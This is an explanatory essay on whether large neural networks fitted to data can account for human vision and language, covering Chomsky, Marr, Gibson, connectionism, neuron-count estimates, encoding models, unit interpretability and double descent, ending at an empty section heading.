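# Whether brute-force fitting of large neural networks can account for human perception and language

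## The question, and what was believed before large networks

Almost every child learns to recognise faces and speak a language, though hardly any adults can state the rules for doing either. Cognitive scientists have disagreed for decades about how this learning works. One possibility is that the brain gradually adjusts a very large number of connections between its cells until its responses suit its environment. On this view, the brain has no rules of vision or grammar at birth and discovers none as it learns.

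Most of the founders of cognitive science thought brute-force fitting could not account for human perception and language. The idea came back into serious discussion because of artificial neural networks, computer programs made of simple connected units that learn from examples. By the late 2010s such programs could recognise faces and handle ordinary text far better than programs built from a few interpretable rules. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argued that brains and these programs belong to the same family of learners. The brain has more than enough connections for this kind of learning. By their figures, a cubic millimetre of cerebral cortex holds about 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable connections each, or roughly 300 million in total, and the whole brain has over 100 trillion.

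### How a network learns a face

FaceNet, a face-recognition network from 2015, is a good example because its task is familiar. Its input is a photograph of a face, 220 by 220 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 145,200 numbers in all. Its output is a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, which can be pictured as a position in a space with 128 dimensions. After successful training, two photographs of the same woman, one in sunlight and one half turned in shadow, land close together, and a photograph of her sister lands further away. To identify the face in a new photograph, the program finds the nearest face whose name it already has.

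Layers of units lie between the input and the output. Each unit takes in numbers from units in the layer before, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own:

output = f(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …)

Here the a's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the connection strengths, called weights or parameters, and f is a fixed function. In the simplest case, f gives 1 if the sum exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. The version of FaceNet that Hasson and colleagues describe has 22 layers and 140 million weights, too many for anyone to set by hand.

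Training sets them instead. It starts from an objective function, which is a score that training tries to improve. FaceNet's score depends on three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. The score gets better as the two embeddings of the same person move together and the stranger's moves away, until a fixed margin separates them. After each batch of photographs the training procedure nudges every weight in the direction that improves the score. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry gives the rule for a simple network with one layer of connections and a known right answer:

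change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × input

Suppose the input is 1, the output should be 1 but is 0.6, and the learning rate is 0.1. The weight then increases by 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.04, so the next time the input is 1, the output will be slightly closer to 1. Networks with many layers also need backpropagation, which passes the error backwards from layer to layer so that weights far from the output are corrected too.

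"Fitting" here means adjusting a network's parameters step by step until its outputs match the data, and "brute force" refers to the large number of parameters and examples. FaceNet was fitted this way to 200 million photographs of 8 million people, without a programmer specifying what a nose is. It could then tell apart people who appeared in none of those photographs, and it scored between 95% and 99% on standard tests.

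Language networks are trained the same way but with a different objective function, often how accurately they predict the next word. No one has to label the training data, because the text already contains the word to be predicted. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had over 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 8 million documents.

To find out whether a brain does anything comparable, researchers have to record its activity, and two methods matter most for studying people. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen from outside the head. It can cover the whole brain, but the oxygen signal changes over seconds, long enough for a speaker to say several words. Electrocorticography (ECoG) tracks activity by the millisecond, using electrodes that surgeons place directly on the surface of the brain. But the electrodes cover only some regions, and only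 patients who need the surgery anyway can take part.

### The child who hears too little

From 1965 onwards the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that general-purpose learning could not account for language. A child hears a limited sample of sentences over a few years, yet ends up with a grammar, an abstract system for producing and understanding sentences unlike any heard before. Children who differ widely in intelligence and motivation arrive at very similar grammars. Chomsky reasoned that if the sentences children hear do not determine the grammar, and the grammar still hardly varies, then much of its general form must already be in the child.

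English questions show the kind of knowledge at issue. "The boy may leave" becomes "May the boy leave?", and "The boy who lives next door may leave" becomes "May the boy who lives next door leave?" The verb "may" moves in front of the whole phrase that names the boy, however long that phrase is. The operation therefore works on phrases, and counting words would not help. Chomsky pointed out that some operations look much simpler on paper, such as reversing the order of all the words, and predicted that no human language would form questions that way. A learner with no prior bias towards phrases would have no reason to reject the simpler operations.

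Chomsky called the child's evidence "degenerate", a word that has misled people. Lasnik and Lidz (2016) distinguish this degeneracy from the slips of the tongue and broken sentences that children certainly hear. They argue that even speech without such errors is limited in scope and carries no information about which kinds of grammatical representation a learner should use to make sense of it.

By 1980 the argument was known as the poverty of the stimulus. In *Rules and Representations*, Chomsky (1980) described systems of mental rules as "mental organs" that grow along a course set by the child's innate endowment. In his view, experience triggers the growth and fixes certain settings, much as food lets a limb grow but doesn't determine that it will be an arm. Ramsey and Stich report that their fellow philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the argument "quite possibly the only important result to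 date" in cognitive science.

The argument has two premises, either of which could be false on its own. The first is that children do not get enough data, which researchers have since tested. The second is that no general learning procedure could reach a grammar from the data children do get. Chomsky based his case for the second on the procedures that linguists, psychologists and philosophers had developed by the 1960s, which sorted and associated pieces of sentences step by step. None of them involved fitting millions of weights.

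### What vision is for

Vision researchers faced their own version of the problem of thin evidence. The eye receives a flat image of a three-dimensional world, and infinitely many scenes could have produced the same image. For example, a small object nearby can produce the same image as a larger one farther away. In the textbook account that Warren (2021) describes in *Information Is Where You Find It*, seeing means working backwards from the image to the scene. Because the image alone cannot determine the scene, the brain must use prior knowledge to infer the likeliest one.

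David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) gave the most influential account of how such a reconstruction might work. Marr defined seeing as working out from images what things are present and where they are, and he divided this process into three stages. The first marks changes of intensity in the image, such as edges and blobs. The second works out the distance and slant of each visible surface relative to the viewer. The third describes the object's three-dimensional shape independently of the viewpoint.

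Marr put shape at the centre of his theory of vision partly because of the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington's patients. Some, with damage to the left parietal lobe, often could not name an object or say what it was for, yet could convey that they had grasped its shape, even from an odd angle. Others, with damage to the right parietal lobe, recognised a water pail from the side but denied that the same pail seen from above could be a pail. Marr concluded that vision can produce a description of an object's shape without knowledge of what the object is.

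The psychologist James Gibson had rejected the idea of reconstruction. On his view, an animal needs to know what its surroundings allow it to do, and he called these possibilities affordances. *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book, lists terrain, shelter, water, fire, tools and other animals among the things that offer them. In an example from Hasson and colleagues, a chair affords a cat a step up to the kitchen counter and a person a seat. Gibson also thought it circular to explain knowledge of the world by assuming that the perceiver already has some. He held that for everything an animal perceives, there must be some pattern in the light that reliably goes with it, and that the animal picks up this pattern directly. When a plane comes in to land, the view streams outwards from the point the plane is heading towards. A pilot who keeps that point on the runway doesn't need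 a three-dimensional model of the airfield.

Warren, who takes Gibson's side, offers a cleaner example: an African river fish that senses objects by the distortions they make in its own weak electric field. An object's electric "shadow" on the fish's skin is wider when the object is bigger or further away, so the fish cannot judge distance from width alone. But for most objects, the steepness of the shadow's edge divided by its peak strength tracks distance, whatever their size or material. The only object that fooled the fish in experiments was a perfect metal sphere, which seemed as far away at 3 cm as a cube at 4.5 cm. Metal spheres are rare in African rivers, so the fish can use this ratio to judge distance there, even though the problem has no unique solution in logic.

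Marr admired the question Gibson asked but thought his answer badly underrated how hard it is to extract the right pattern from the light, even granting that the light contains it. He was willing to accept Gibson's kind of account for simpler animals. A housefly lands when the view ahead expands fast enough, and it will chase a distant elephant as if it were a nearby fly, because it registers only a small moving patch. Marr doubted that the fly has any explicit representation of the world around it, but he did not believe human vision could work the same way.

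Neither man had a convincing account of learning. A result in Warren's paper hints at what networks would later bring to the dispute. A student trained a simple network to catch a ball and varied how closely the visual input correlated with where the ball would land. The amount of training the network needed began to fall once the correlation passed 0.90, and it dropped sharply above 0.95. This was only a student project, but it shows a program finding one of Gibson's patterns by fitting.

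### Small networks in 1986

Networks that learn by adjusting weights go back to the 1950s. They fell out of favour after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of connections cannot learn certain elementary distinctions, such as "one or the other but not both". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation, a way to train networks with intermediate layers, which can learn such distinctions. That year Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues also published two volumes of network models of memory, speech, reading and much else. Their approach became known as connectionism.

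The most heavily criticised model dealt with English verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, accepted that rules are a good way to describe what speakers will and will not say, but disputed that speakers have the rules in their heads. Their network took the sound of a verb in the present tense and produced the sound of its past tense, using one procedure for both regular verbs like "walk" and irregular ones like "go". According to Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), it did more than memorise, because it could also produce past tenses for verbs it had not been trained on. Children often say "went" correctly at first, then switch to "goed" as they pick up the "-ed" pattern, and later return to "went". Psychologists had taken this as a sign of a child discovering a rule, but the network's errors seemed to follow the same pattern.

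Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique. They found the model's account of language far too simple. They also objected that the proportion of regular to irregular verbs had changed partway through training, which could have produced the dip by itself. Later modellers evened out the proportions, though not completely, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats the dispute as open.

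Other doubts applied to networks in general. Networks needed many repetitions to learn something, whereas a person told once of a death in the family remembers it for life. Training on new material often erased what a network had learned before. Backpropagation did not resemble anything neurons do. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that networks could not account for the systematic structure of thought. Many researchers still took up connectionism. In 1990, Jeffrey Elman showed that a small network with a memory for context could predict which words may come next, even across embedded clauses. But these systems were small and their inputs carefully chosen, so a sceptic could accept every result and still doubt that the method would ever cope with a real street or conversation.

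### Three claims

When large networks began to handle perception and language, some people drew much stronger conclusions than others. Psychologists often call fast, automatic thinking, such as recognising a face or following a sentence, System 1, and slow, deliberate reasoning System 2. Hasson and colleagues make their case for System 1 and leave open how far it extends to System 2. Even within System 1, three claims are distinct: that a fitted network can do the task, that the brain learns the task in the same general way, and that fitting explains the ability.

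Testing a network on a task shows whether it can do the task, but not whether human brains do it the same way. FaceNet's scores would be just as good if human brains recognised faces by an entirely different method.

Whether the brain learns in the same way is a separate question, because an algorithm can solve a problem that the brain solves differently. Marr knew this from his own work. He and Tomaso Poggio devised an algorithm for matching the images from the left and right eyes, but evidence from human observers later convinced them that the brain does not use it. Their next algorithm started from the same theory of the problem and fitted the human evidence much better. The answer also depends on what "the same general way" means. Few people think that neurons run backpropagation exactly as a computer does, and Hasson and colleagues grant that brains and networks differ in their wiring,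 learning rules and objectives. They claim a family resemblance, which is easier to defend than a detailed match but harder to test.

Even if the resemblance is real, it may not explain how people see or speak. Marr complained that artificial intelligence researchers had for too long mistaken a program that performs a task for a theory of the task. He held that a theory must state what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute, and he thought that studying neurons without one was like trying to understand flight by looking at feathers. He counted Chomsky's grammar as a theory in this sense, although it did not explain how a brain might use it. Critics of today's network models make a related complaint, that a system with millions of parameters is too complicated to give any insight into the brain. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research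 programme*, defend the models as a language for stating hypotheses about the brain precisely enough to test them. Researchers can change a network's wiring, training data or objective and see which version best matches brain activity and human behaviour.

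## Evidence from the visual brain, 2004 to 2019

Before researchers could compare networks with brains in this way, they needed a rough idea of how many neurons take part in seeing one object. Theories of object recognition disagreed. Some allowed for a "grandmother cell", an imagined neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. Others held that every object activates a huge population of neurons, each of which also helps to represent many other objects. FaceNet is closer to the second view, since all 128 numbers in its embedding help to describe every face. If the brain used only a handful of cells per object, it would be much less like such a network.

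### How many neurons respond to one picture

Levy, Hasson and Malach (2004), in *One Picture Is Worth at Least a Million Neurons*, made an estimate from fMRI. (Hasson later co-wrote *Direct-fit to nature*.) A scanner measures blood oxygen, but neurons communicate in spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, so the researchers needed a way to convert between the two. They worked out the conversion in the primary visual cortex (V1), where the behaviour of single neurons was already well known from recordings in animals.

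Volunteers in the scanner watched a moving pattern of stripes, all at one angle. A cubic millimetre of V1 holds about 60,000 neurons. Levy and colleagues assumed that between 20% and 50% of these respond to stripes at some angle, while the rest prefer other things, such as particular colours. Because each neuron has a favourite angle, stripes at a single angle draw out only 32% to 60% of the spikes that the responsive neurons could produce. At its peak, a V1 neuron fires about 45 times a second. Multiplying the cautious values together, and then the generous ones, gives:

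60,000 × 0.2 × 0.32 × 45 = 172,800 spikes per second per cubic millimetre

60,000 × 0.5 × 0.60 × 45 = 810,000 spikes per second per cubic millimetre

The stripes raised the fMRI signal in V1 by 0.6% on average. Dividing both results by 0.6 gives, for a 1% rise in signal, roughly 288,000 to 1,350,000 spikes per second in each cubic millimetre, which the paper rounds to 300,000 and 1,300,000.

The volunteers also saw one photograph of a face and one of a house. In the right hemisphere, the face raised the signal by 0.14% in about 700 cubic millimetres of a region that responds most strongly to faces. At the cautious rate, this amounts to 0.14 × 288,000 × 700, or about 28 million spikes per second. To estimate the number of neurons, the researchers divided by the firing rate of a busy neuron in that region. Based on monkey recordings, they estimated this rate at 20 spikes per second, but allowed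 for as many as 45. The cautious estimate uses 45, since a higher rate implies fewer neurons, and comes to about 630,000 neurons. The generous one is 0.14 × 1,350,000 × 700 ÷ 20, or about 6.6 million. Adding the left hemisphere and calculating separately for each volunteer gave 1.1 to 12 million neurons in the face region. Over the whole visual cortex, the face activated 30 to 300 million neurons and the house 40 to 400 million.

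The paper's abstract gives a figure of "about two hundred million" neurons for the whole visual cortex, while its conclusion says at least 30 million, which is the bottom of the range for a face. The paper doesn't derive the two hundred million, but it is probably meant as a typical value, since the midpoints of the two ranges are 165 and 220 million. The lower figure is much safer to quote, because Levy and colleagues cite an estimate that the brain's energy supply can support only about 30 million active neurons at once. Their minimum for a face just fits within that limit, but two hundred million is more than six times as high.

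The ranges are wide because three uncertain quantities are multiplied: the responsive fraction, the share of maximal firing and the firing rate in the face region. The method also assumes that the conversion rate between neural activity and fMRI signal in V1 holds elsewhere. V1 has denser blood vessels, so the same neural activity produces a larger signal there, and ignoring this makes the count for the face region too low. Other assumptions could make the count too high. The fMRI signal follows the input that neurons receive more closely than the spikes they send, and blurs together several seconds of activity. The researchers also conceded that perhaps only the few most active neurons represent the picture, and the scanner cannot distinguish neurons that help to represent a face from those that merely respond to it.

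Levy and colleagues concluded from the count that a brain that stores memories as combinations of neurons won't run short of distinct patterns. Ten neurons can represent ten pictures if each neuron stands for one picture, but 120 if each picture is represented by a combination of three neurons. The face region has about 50 million neurons, of which at least a million, or 2%, respond to one face. If neurons respond independently, there are more than 10 to the power of 2,000,000 ways to pick a million out of 50 million. These patterns are possible in principle, though nobody could remember that many faces. Neighbouring neurons also tend to fire together, which reduces the number, but not enough to change the conclusion. The researcher Daniel Elton drew on the neuron count in 2020 when he restated the argument of Hasson and colleagues.

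### Cells that recognise Jennifer Aniston

A year later, recordings from single neurons seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied eight epilepsy patients. Surgeons had put electrodes deep into their brains to find where their seizures started. The electrodes reached the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

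In a first session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, animals, buildings and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made a neuron fire, and later showed three to eight different views of the same subjects. One neuron in the hippocampus fired at all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It responded weakly or not at all to other faces, animals and buildings, and not at all to photographs of her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient fired at photographs of Halle Berry, at a drawing of her, at Berry masked as Catwoman and at her written name, but not at other people dressed as Catwoman. One small cluster of cells fired at both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the cells were responding to what the patient thought the building was.

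The electrodes recorded 993 units, each a single neuron or a few neurons whose spikes could not be told apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different views of the same person or thing. Researchers later called such neurons concept cells.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not think they had found grandmother cells, although the cells look very like them. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things. Also, a person knows thousands of people and objects, and a session lasted about half an hour. The researchers pointed out that if each neuron responded to only one person or object, the chance of showing the right photograph would be tiny. More probably, each cell also responds to other things that nobody had time to show.

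The numbers are closer to those of Levy and colleagues than they first appear. About 13% of the units responded to anything, and those that did responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average, so a typical picture set off roughly 0.4% of all the units. That is less than the 2% in the face region, and it may be inflated because the researchers had chosen pictures that had already triggered responses. But if it held across ten million neurons, one picture would still activate nearly 40,000. Reber, Bausch and colleagues' *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019) covered 4,917 units in 25 patients and showed that a program could read the category of a new picture from the pattern across many units in the same part of the brain.

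The two studies also examined different parts of the brain, which probably have different jobs. Quian Quiroga and colleagues noted that patients who lose parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still see normally. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) argue that a full memory combines the sensory detail in the graded responses of visual areas with the more abstract code of concept cells. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* supports the link with memory. Patients learned a story and then slept, and the neurons for the people and things in the story became active again during slow-wave sleep. Concept cells are therefore weak evidence against large populations in vision itself, but they do show that abstract, highly selective units exist somewhere in the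 brain, and any account based on fitting has to allow for them.

### How to test a network against a brain

To study what neurons compute, which counting them cannot show, researchers use an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from a description of what a person or animal sees or hears. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial on the method for fMRI, treats each kind of description as a hypothesis. A film clip, for example, could be described by how much movement there is in each part of the screen, or by the kinds of object in view. If the kinds of object predict activity in some part of the brain, that part probably carries information about objects. To test a neural network as a hypothesis, researchers use its embedding of each picture as the description.

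Suppose a small network describes every picture with two numbers. A neuron fires 8 spikes at a picture with the numbers 2 and 0, 2 spikes at one with 0 and 1, and 12 spikes at one with 2 and 2. The regression finds the weights that best turn the network's numbers into spikes. Here they are 4 and 2:

predicted spikes = 4 × first number + 2 × second number

This matches the responses to all three pictures perfectly, but that proves very little, since a regression with enough weights can match any set of responses. The real test is predicting responses to held-out pictures, which were not used to choose the weights.

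| New picture | Network's numbers | Predicted spikes | Measured spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 2, 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Dog | 1, 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Car | 1, 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Pear | 1, 0 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation between the predicted and measured spikes is 0.8, so the model accounts for 64% (0.8 squared) of the variance in the neuron's response from picture to picture.

Some of the 36% of variance that the network leaves unexplained is noise. A neuron shown the same picture of a cup twice may fire 9 spikes and then 11, and no model could predict that difference from the picture. Researchers repeat the pictures to estimate how much of the variance is consistent, which sets the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach. If the ceiling in this example were 75%, the network would explain 0.64 ÷ 0.75, or about 85%, of the explainable variance. Researchers often publish this adjusted score, so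 a modest raw score can look impressive when the ceiling is low.

The regression is usually linear, so it can only weight the network's numbers and add them up. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) explains why this matters when researchers compare networks or layers. A more flexible regression could turn the output of an early layer into something like the output of a late one, and the researchers would then credit the network with computation done by the regression. But even a linear regression has weights fitted to the brain data, so it shows that the information is in the network in an easily accessible form, not that any unit behaves like a particular neuron.

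### Networks that learned to sort objects

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known use of this method in vision. It used recordings from two macaque monkeys and focused on the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which researchers had found very hard to model. IT is the last in a chain of visual areas that support object recognition. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. The objects varied in position, size and angle, and stood against unrelated backgrounds that gave no clue to what they were. Each image appeared for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, an area one step earlier in the chain.

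Yamins and colleagues first generated nearly 6,000 small networks and scored each one on how accurately a simple classifier could sort the objects using the network's output, and on how well that output predicted the IT recordings. They chose about a third of the networks at random, a third by searching for accurate sorting and a third by searching for good predictions of IT. In all three groups, the networks that sorted objects better also tended to predict the neurons better. The correlation was 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those chosen for sorting. The best sorters predicted IT as well as the networks chosen to predict it, and sorted objects better than those networks did.

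The researchers then built a larger network of four layers, choosing its design by how well it recognised a separate set of objects on different backgrounds. On the test images it matched the accuracy of a classifier that used the monkeys' IT neurons. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at a typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best of the comparison models, which included HMAX, a model other researchers had designed specifically to explain the higher visual areas. The layer below the top predicted V4 best, explaining 51.7% of the variance there, compared with 34.1% for the best comparison model.

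Yamins and colleagues tested whether the network predicted IT neurons only because those neurons respond to categories, such as boats or chairs. They compared it with a hypothetical observer that knew every category label perfectly. The observer predicted IT responses better than chance but clearly worse than the network did, and it explained almost nothing in V4. The network had evidently learned something about how the visual system gets from an image to a category, beyond the category itself.

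Many researchers took the result as support for the idea that the brain arrives at its visual code by optimisation. The network was trained only to recognise objects, and data on V4 and IT neurons entered only in the final regression. This training was enough to produce layers that resembled successive areas of the monkey's brain, in the right order. The result fits the view of learning that Hasson and colleagues later defended. Ivanova and colleagues similarly write that researchers usually infer that the network and the brain are subject to similar constraints on what they optimise.

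But the experiment did not show how a monkey learns. In the first stage, the search adjusted 57 design settings, such as the number of layers and the firing thresholds, while the individual connection strengths were random within limits set by the search. Training FaceNet, by contrast, adjusted every weight. Yamins and colleagues were careful to describe an "evolutionary/developmental process" that selects for recognition, and much of that selection could have happened through evolution, before the monkey saw anything. All the results are therefore compatible with innate structure. Every candidate network also processed images in stages, roughly as the visual cortex does, and the researchers concluded that neither this structure nor good performance was enough on its own.

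The networks also left about half of the explainable variance at single IT sites unexplained. They did better across the whole population, where their match to the pattern of which images evoked similar responses came close to the noise ceiling. Critics have since found important differences between networks and brains that such scores can miss, as the title of *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* indicates.

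### What a single unit does

If a million neurons respond to one face, and the same region must also handle every other face, each neuron must help represent many faces. Researchers studying artificial networks seemed to find a more extreme version. A well-known unit in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units uses the same units to represent unrelated concepts. On that account, an observer can learn very little from a single unit, and researchers often trained a second network to separate the concepts in the first.

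In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a misreading. He had helped to find the original evidence for superposition and now works at the AI company Goodfire. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks the famous unit detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Counting a unit's positive and negative responses separately, he estimates that about 90% of units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Some odd combinations come from a unit's history. One unit began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

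Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Other researchers soon supplied firmer numbers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined both what makes a language model's units fire and what they add to its output. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Some units do have unrelated uses. One in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. But it rarely does both at once, so the context usually makes its role clear. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, likewise found that most units have a single dominant role, though some do mix several.

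This weakens, but doesn't refute, the complaint that a network with millions of weights is too complicated for anyone to learn about the brain from it. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work internally, according to *Media Monitor*. Knowing what each unit does is also far from knowing how the units work together.

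Even when each unit has a clear job, representing something can take many units. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those units had something to do with the fact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units 23 open language models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the same family, larger models needed more units but a smaller share of their total. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 needed about 14,000 for each word or piece of a word, and the largest about 286,000.

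## How models with more parameters than data came to predict well, 2016 to 2019

Brute-force fitting needs very large models, which statistics textbooks long warned against. A model with more parameters than observations can usually match every observation exactly, including measurement errors. It may then predict new cases badly because it has learned chance patterns in its training data, which statisticians call overfitting.

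Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use the example of predicting from colour and softness whether a mango at the Groningen market is good. A shopper could plot the mangoes already tasted on a chart and draw a line between the good and the bad. A straight line may be too crude, since both rock-hard and mushy mangoes are bad. A line that winds enough to classify every tasted mango correctly also bends around the one that looked perfect but had a worm in it, so it may misjudge new mangoes that look similar. Textbooks drew this trade-off as a U-shaped curve, in which error on new cases first falls and then rises as the model grows.

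The mathematical theory behind this picture limits how far the two kinds of error can drift apart:

error on new cases − error on training cases < roughly √(capacity ÷ number of examples)

Capacity measures how flexibly a class of models can fit any set of labels, and in networks it grows with the number of weights. Once it rivals the number of examples, the limit is too loose to guarantee anything. One standard textbook went further and warned that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this was only an intuition. The theorems give no guarantee for large models, but they don't imply that those models will fail.

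### Shuffled labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one, so a ship might be labelled "frog". Because these labels had no connection to the pictures, a network could get them right only by memorising them. A network with about 1.65 million weights memorised all 50,000, but it labelled 9.78% of new photographs correctly, about what guessing would achieve.

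The researchers trained the same network in the same way on the correct labels. It again fitted every training photograph, but this time it got 85.75% of the new ones right. They had switched off the usual precautions against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. Turning these back on raised the score to about 89%, so the precautions helped but were not the main reason the network predicted well. The researchers also tried random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and a larger network fitted 95% of them.

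Capacity cannot explain the difference between 9.78% and 85.75%, because it was the same in both runs. Any explanation has to involve the data as well. The team also randomised only some of the labels. Predictions got steadily worse as the share of random labels rose, but they did not collapse.

*Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) gives a geometric reason why fitting a wrong label exactly can do so little harm. If a triangle has a training example at each corner, one of them mislabelled, and a program blends the labels smoothly in between, its predictions are wrong only near the mislabelled corner, in a quarter of the triangle. With ten inputs instead of two, the equivalent shape has eleven corners, and the region of wrong predictions shrinks to 1/2¹⁰ of the whole, or about 0.1%. Networks don't blend labels in this way, but the example shows that a model can fit a wrong label exactly and still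 predict correctly almost everywhere around it.

### One observation and two weights

If many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, something must determine which one training finds. The smallest possible case has two inputs, two weights and one observation:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with x = (1, 1) and y = 2

Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly, including (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1). For a new case, x = (1, 0), these three pairs predict 2, 5 and 1, and nothing in the data shows which prediction is right.

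The training procedure determines which exact fit the model reaches. Suppose both weights start at zero and each step changes a weight by 0.1 × error × input. The first step adds 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 to both weights, the second adds 0.16 to both, and they approach (1, 1). This exact fit has the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Its norm is 1.41, against 2 for (2, 0) and 5.83 for (5, −3). Training reaches it without any explicit penalty on large weights, because of the learning rule and the starting point. From a start at (3, 0), the same rule would end at (2.5, −0.5). *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) includes a short proof that training from zero finds the smallest-norm fit in any linear regression, provided the steps are small enough.

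### The second descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured how prediction error changes as a model grows past the point where it can fit all its training data. They trained simple networks of increasing size on 10,000 handwritten digits. The error on new digits first fell and then rose, following the textbook U-shaped curve. It peaked at 10,000 units, one per training digit, where the network could only just fit its data and was useless at telling new digits apart. Beyond the peak the error fell again, ending below the lowest point of the U. The researchers named this pattern double descent. A more ordinary network, trained on 4,000 digits with ten outputs per digit, peaked at about 40,000 weights, one per output for each training digit. It reached that number with only about 50 units in its middle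 layer.

Adding a second observation to the two-weight example reproduces the peak. Let the true weights be (1, 1), and let the new observation be x = (1, 1.01) with y = 2.1. The true value is 2.01, so the measurement is off by 0.09. The only weights that now fit both observations are (−8, 10). For x = (1, 0), this model predicts −8, when the right answer is 1.

Adding a third input that is unrelated to y, and happens to be 1 in the first observation and 0 in the second, again allows many exact fits. The one with the smallest weights is about (1.04, 1.05, −0.09), which predicts 1.04 for the same new case (with the third input at 0). The irrelevant input improves the prediction because the first two weights no longer have to fit the measurement error on their own.

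Hastie and colleagues give the general result for linear regression without a penalty, when the inputs are uncorrelated and there are many parameters and observations. Let g be the number of parameters divided by the number of observations, s² the variance of the noise in y, and r² the sum of the squared true weights. The expected squared error, leaving out the noise in the new case itself, has two parts:

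variance = s²g/(1 − g) below g = 1, and s²/(g − 1) above it

bias = 0 below g = 1, and r²(1 − 1/g) above it

The variance is the error from fitting noise, and the bias is the error that would remain if the noise averaged out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains the bias geometrically. Each observation gives information about the true rule along only one direction. With ten times as many parameters as observations (g = 10), the data cover a tenth of the directions, and the smallest-norm fit misses on average 90% of the rule's squared length.

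| g | Variance | Bias | Total if s² = 1 and r² = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | s² | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9s² | 0 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 10s² | 0.09r² | 10.5 |
| 2 | s² | 0.5r² | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.11s² | 0.9r² | 4.6 |

The second descent appears between g = 1.1 and g = 2, but it doesn't bring the error down to a useful level. A model that always predicts zero would have an error of 5, and a model with ten parameters per observation does hardly better. The small model at g = 0.5 has a lower error than any of the large ones.

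Hastie and colleagues found a different result when the inputs have structure. In this case, every input is a noisy reading of the same few hidden factors, and y depends on those factors. The error can then keep falling however large the model becomes, because each extra input gives more information about the factors. Photographs are plausibly closer to this case, since neighbouring pixels mostly show the same surface. A larger model therefore helps when the data have structure that the training method happens to favour. A preference for small weights favours the directions in which the inputs vary most, and these are often, though not always, the informative ones.

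In linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, a well-chosen penalty on large weights gives better predictions than an exact fit at every model size. Small weights only partly explain why models predict well. Zhang and colleagues fitted a simple model exactly to images of handwritten digits and found that processing the images first cut its error from 1.2% to 0.6%, even though the norm of the solution rose from 220 to 390. The formulas for linear regression apply to real networks only where training hardly changes the weights. Most useful networks learn their own features during training, which linear regression does not do.

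### How to count, and whether any of it was new

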